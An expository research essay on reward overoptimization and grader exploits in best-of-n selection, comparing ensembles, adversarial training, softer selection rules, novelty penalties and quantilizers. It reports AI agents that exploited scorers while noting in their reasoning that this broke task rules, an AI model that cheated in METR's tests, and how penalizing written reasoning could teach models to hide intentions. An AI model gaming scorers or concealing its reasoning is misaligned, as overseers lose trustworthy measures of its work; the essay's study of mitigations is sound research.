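Exploits can raise scores during training. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside describes how one of its models improved by 20% on a coding benchmark, to about 64%, over a weekend of reinforcement learning. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, and the company traced the improvement to an exploit. NIST, the US standards agency, also warns that models may have had chances to learn such strategies in training.

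It is harder to show that this happened with the ExploitGym agents. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behavior arose in training, and they had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehavior.

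The agents often wrote in their reasoning that their actions were outside the task's rules, so they had not misunderstood what people wanted. But an agent that writes that it needs to understand the scorer could want the score itself, want the task to count as finished, or be repeating a strategy that worked in training. The written reasoning is also useful evidence only while developers avoid penalizing models for what they write there, since a penalty could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such penalties.

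Experiments could help separate the explanations. Researchers could convince an agent that nobody will score its work. An agent that wants a high score would then have no reason to study the scorer, while one acting from habit might study it anyway. Researchers could also give an agent a task whose scorer plainly marks the right answer wrong. An agent that cares about the task itself should still give the right answer. The problems in *EvilGenie* whose tests contradict the instructions are similar but inconclusive, because an agent could reasonably take the tests as a better guide to what the user wants.

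## Whether better graders or gentler selection remove the failure

Developers can try to keep an exploit from being selected, whatever led the generator to write it, by improving the grader or changing how the system uses the grader's scores. How well these repairs work is relevant to Turner's warning, because people interpret the same rising and falling curves in two ways.

Overoptimization may be a result of weak graders. In the gold-model experiments, quality fell less when the grader was larger, and with a strong process reward model it had not declined at 1,860 draws. If graders keep improving, the decline should occur only at values of n larger than anyone uses. Shah's view that a grader needs to be robust rather than perfect is consistent with this reading.

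The other reading is that any fixed grader fails under enough search. A wide enough search will find the text the grader scores highest, which is unlikely to be the best text. A better grader only delays this failure, and the delay shrinks as computing gets cheaper and generators become more capable.

Both readings can be right about different values of n. The disagreement is over whether graders will stay reliable under as much search as people run in practice. If repairing the grader removes the decline while selection still uses the argmax, that supports the first reading. The argmax was at least part of the problem if a new selection rule removes the decline with the same grader.

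### Several graders instead of one

Early work on improving the grader concentrated on ensembles, which are groups of reward models that score the same answer. Because the models make somewhat different mistakes, the others can offset the error when one overrates a bad answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, and combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

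The invented scores in the table show how these rules differ, with a penalty of half the variance.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Bad, fools one model | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 2.4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Bad, fools all five | 1.1, 1.2, 1.1, 1.2, 1.1 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

Averaging the five reward models' scores ranks an answer that fools one model above the good answer, because one huge score outweighs four low ones. The other two rules for combining the scores rank the good answer higher. None of the three rules helps against an answer that fools all five models.

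Coste and colleagues tested graders of 44 million parameters with up to 12,500 draws. They saw no decline in true reward under the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty, even when they flipped a quarter of the training labels. Simply averaging the scores did lead to overoptimization with flipped labels. At the largest n, ensembles achieved up to about 30% more true reward than the average single grader with clean labels, and up to about 75% more with flipped labels. Ensembles still helped when each grader was about as large as the policy.

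So weak graders caused much of the decline in that experiment. But a gold model can't reveal biases it shares with the graders.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each network into a reward model five times per task. The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar answers, but on summaries and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 winners more than half the time.

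Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. On Reddit posts, the summaries they selected beat a single draw 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. These win rates were measured with a larger reward model trained on the same data. The researchers used at most 64 draws, which is too few to show whether quality would eventually fall.

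Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further and exposed habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. The share of helpful-assistant answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues think the members extrapolate in the same wrong way on answers far from their training data, so their agreement on those answers is poor evidence of quality.

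Habits that graders share can also affect best-of-n, because they often concern common features of answers. If a base policy wrote lists 8% of the time and every grader in the ensemble ranked lists first, best-of-16 would return a list 74% of the time. If each of five graders overrates one answer in 100, all five overrate the same answer once in ten billion when their errors are independent, and once in 100 when they share the error.

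Later work reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three output layers did about as well as three separate reward models in reinforcement learning. But the three layers share almost all of the network, so they lack the separate pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews newer designs that combine specialized sub-networks inside one reward model, which usually makes scoring slower.

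### Training the grader on its mistakes

Adversarial training tries to remove the grader's errors. Developers look for bad answers that the grader overrates, label them as bad, and train the grader on them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin et al., 2025) is one example. Lightman's team did something similar when it collected convincing wrong solutions, and so did Zhao's team when it taught verifiers to reject solutions cut off after one sentence.

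The method depends on someone being able to recognize an exploit once the search has found it. An answer key makes this possible for school mathematics, but nobody could recognize the exploit in a plan that fools even Turner's panel of enhanced humans. The method also depends on future exploits resembling past ones. KataGo kept losing to new attacks after training against old ones, and *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that examples of good answers are fairly easy to collect but a complete catalogue of exploits is impossible.

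Developers using best-of-n don't need to find every exploit, because the n × p limit depends only on the exploits' total probability. If retraining fixed the exploits that make up 99% of that probability, a developer could take 100 times as many draws at the same risk, however many rare exploits remained. The argument about unlimited search assumes a fixed grader, so when developers keep retraining the grader, it applies only to each version separately. It is still unclear whether the corrections keep up with the generator.

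### A selection rule that tolerates more draws

Huang and colleagues left the grader alone and replaced the argmax with a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It favors high scores without always taking the highest one. A setting called β controls how cautious it is, with larger values meaning more caution. The method works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Give each answer with score r a weight of (r − λ)/β, or zero if r is below the cutoff λ. Choose λ so that the weights average one.
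3. Go through N answers in turn, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any answer could have. In the theory these are fresh draws, but the experiments reused the first set.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one more ordinary draw.

The method multiplies each answer's probability under the base policy by a factor roughly equal to the answer's weight. If scores can't exceed R, this factor can't exceed (R − λ)/β, no matter how many answers the system draws. In best-of-n, the factor can be as large as n.

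In the earlier example with a peak at 16 draws, wrong answers score 0, correct ones 1 and a rare exploit 2. With very many draws, the method's results depend only on β.

| β | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 51% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a β of 0.3, the method keeps its 99.3% accuracy even with a million draws, whereas best-of-1,000 returned a correct answer only 37% of the time. But at a β of 0.001, the method returns only the exploit. It can still optimize too hard, but that risk now depends on β, which can stay the same as the number of draws rises.

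However, choosing the best β requires knowing the grader's average error and the coverage coefficient, which measures how hard good answers are to find by sampling. Developers rarely know either, so in practice they would need some true scores to tune β. The method also guarantees only a minimum quality, so quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above that minimum.

With a small reward model called OASST as the grader, best-of-n's accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell for several generators, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy rose steadily. The researchers then compared four reward models, using Phi-3-Mini as the generator and up to 8,192 draws. The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the generator alone.

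| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism, best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | 13.1% | 12.4% |

The comparison favors InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose its best β but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 draws. Even so, a better grader helped much more than a better selection rule. With best-of-n, replacing OASST with Armo-RM turned a 5.6% loss into a 13.1% gain. Keeping OASST and switching to InferenceTimePessimism produced a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error.

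These results support the first reading, at least for school mathematics. They don't rule out that accuracy with the larger graders peaked at some smaller n. Huang and colleagues expect the selection rule to matter more when quality isn't simply right or wrong, as when someone judges a whole proof rather than only its final answer.

### Softer choices and how to tune them

Khalaf and colleagues tested a simpler alternative called soft best-of-n. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(s × r), where r is the answer's score and s sets how much scores count. At s = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as s grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the four answers about boiling water on Everest, with s = 5, it would return the confident wrong essay 63% of the time and the correct answer 23% of the time, whereas best-of-4 always returns the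 essay.

Exponential weights are risky when an exploit's score is extreme. In the example with three kinds of answer, soft best-of-n with unlimited draws gets at most 85% right at any setting of s, because the exploit's score of 2 gets so much weight. In their analysis, Khalaf and colleagues replace scores with percentiles, which removes the advantage of an extreme score. The best setting of s then gets about 98% right.

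They also introduced Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many answers and returns the highest-scoring one. If the scores are percentiles, the resulting distribution is within 0.007 nats of the ideal result of training with a KL penalty at the same average score. The method therefore approximates such training with little computation, but it does not prevent the failure by itself, since true reward also rose and then fell in their experiments.

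To find the best setting for any of these methods, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, turns the proxy scores into percentiles, and calculates how average true reward changes as selection gets harder. It then looks for the setting at which the change is zero. For best-of-n, if r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the condition is

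∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + n × ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0.

The true scores might come from people, or from a judge too expensive to use on every answer. Developers need them only once, but the scored sample has to include answers that exploit the grader. If an exploit appears on average once in 1,000 draws, a sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of missing it. HedgeTune would then find no decline in true reward and recommend more draws. The algorithm also assumes that true reward has at most one peak, which isn't guaranteed.

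### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* keeps the rule of choosing the highest-scoring answer but lowers the scores of unusual answers. The researchers train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base policy. The predictor should make larger errors on unusual answers, so the system subtracts a multiple of the squared error from each answer's reward model score. Training the predictor requires questions and generated answers but no labels.

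The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator, OASST as the grader and up to 512 draws. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions but also tested it on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical tasks. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of draws, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
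|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. Accuracy still fell by 1.5 percentage points from its peak, although the paper describes it as rising throughout. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative, and compares the new method's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at 512 draws. With both methods at 512 draws, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

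On the two harder sets, ignoring the grader and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best. Since using this grader was worse than using none, it was plainly weak, and these results provide little evidence about strong graders. Performance on GSM8K also declined with two other small reward models from a 2025 series.

The reward model ranked a wordy, wrong solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct solution from 976th to first. But the wordy solution had also ignored the required format for the final answer, so the penalty may have caught the strange format rather than the bad reasoning. It could therefore miss a wrong answer in a familiar style or demote an unusually good one.

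The larger predictors reproduced the features better but gave lower accuracy at 512 draws, because they also became good at reproducing unusual answers. Developers therefore need true scores to choose the predictor's design and the strength of the penalty, even though training does not require them.

Turner anticipated penalties of this kind. If a designer gives suspicious plans a very low score, the penalty becomes part of the grader, and the designer still needs a score that is right across all possible plans. In best-of-n, the penalized score must likewise be right across all possible texts, since unlimited draws would return whichever text scores highest after the penalty.

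### Quantilization and the base distribution

Turner complains more broadly that these repairs add one part to counter harm that another part causes. The essay quotes a comparison with a toaster whose builder adds a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast. The criticism fits ensembles and penalties, which leave the search for the highest score running but are meant to keep it from succeeding. It fits quantilization less well, because a quantilizer doesn't search for the highest score.

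Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks answers from a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, a system could draw 1,000 answers, keep the 100 highest-scoring ones and return any of those. No answer is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so average harm can grow at most tenfold when q = 0.1. This holds whatever errors the grader makes and however many answers the system draws. In the example with three kinds of answer, q = 0.1 gives a correct answer 99% of the time and the exploit 1% of the time.

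Turner asked what the base distribution would be and how to choose the threshold. If every sequence of actions is equally likely, there may be no value of q for which most plans in the top fraction actually make diamonds.

For ordinary tasks, a language model provides a much better base distribution. Its answers mostly resemble things people have written, and good ones are common enough for repeated sampling to find, as results on competition problems showed. If the model has never trained against the grader, answers that exploit the grader arise by accident and are usually rare.

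That protection weakens when people want plans beyond what the model normally writes. Suppose the desired plan appears once in ten billion draws, and an exploit with a higher score appears once in a million. The exploit then outnumbers the plan 10,000 to one at the top of the ranking. A quantilizer with a small q returns the exploit, and one with a large q almost never returns the plan. Quantilizers are safe only if good answers are much more common than bad ones with equally high scores.

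Other gentle selection rules face the same difficulty. Huang and colleagues proved that any method using the same draws and scores has an unavoidable worst-case loss, which grows with the coverage coefficient C. For a grader error ε of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, this loss is about 0.02 when C is 50 but 0.25 when C is 10,000. Turner asked why it should be possible to optimize powerfully with a seriously flawed grader just by avoiding the argmax. The theorem suggests that this often isn't possible when the desired answers are far from what the generator usually writes.

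Quantilizing each step separately gives little protection over long plans. If a system does this for 20 steps with q = 0.1, it can make a complete plan up to 10^20 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The base distribution may also be untrustworthy. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests without any best-of-n selection. If a generator cheated in 5% of its attempts, quantilizing with q = 0.1 could raise that to 50%.

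### Where the peak would move

Turner doubted that graders and actors could improve together so that the actor can never exploit the current grader. An experiment based on this idea could still help decide between the two readings. Researchers could pair each generation of generators with the best graders available at the time and run best-of-n with n far larger than normal. They could then measure quality with a check that neither model had trained on and find where it peaks.

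The first reading would gain support if the peak moved to larger n faster than developers increased the n they use. The second would gain support if the peak stayed within the range developers use, or moved to smaller n because stronger generators produced more exploits.

The position of the peak could mislead, however. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, the n with the best guarantee grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3), where C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the grader's error, while the possible shortfall at that n grows as (C × ε²)^(1/3). If C and ε both halve, the shortfall halves but the best n stays the same, even though both the grader and the model being sampled have improved.

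A better generator can even make accuracy peak after fewer draws. In the example with three kinds of answer, suppose the probability of a correct answer rises from 30% to 90% while the probability of the exploit stays at 0.1%. Accuracy then peaks at 3 draws instead of 16, because there is less to gain from more draws, and the peak rises from 98% to 99.6%.

Researchers would therefore also need to record how often exploits win at each n. In this example, exploits make up half of the returned answers at about 690 draws with either generator. That number of draws changes only if exploits become rarer or more common, so it is a better measure of what is in dispute than the peak is.

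Existing experiments cover parts of this test. The 2022 gold-model study compared policies and graders of different sizes. Huang and colleagues used several generators and four reward models, but these came from different model families, so they don't form a sequence of generations. The most informative version of the test would include generators trained against the graders that later select their answers. A grader could then improve on every fixed test while exploits dominated the selected answers at a smaller n, because the generator had learned to produce exploits more often.
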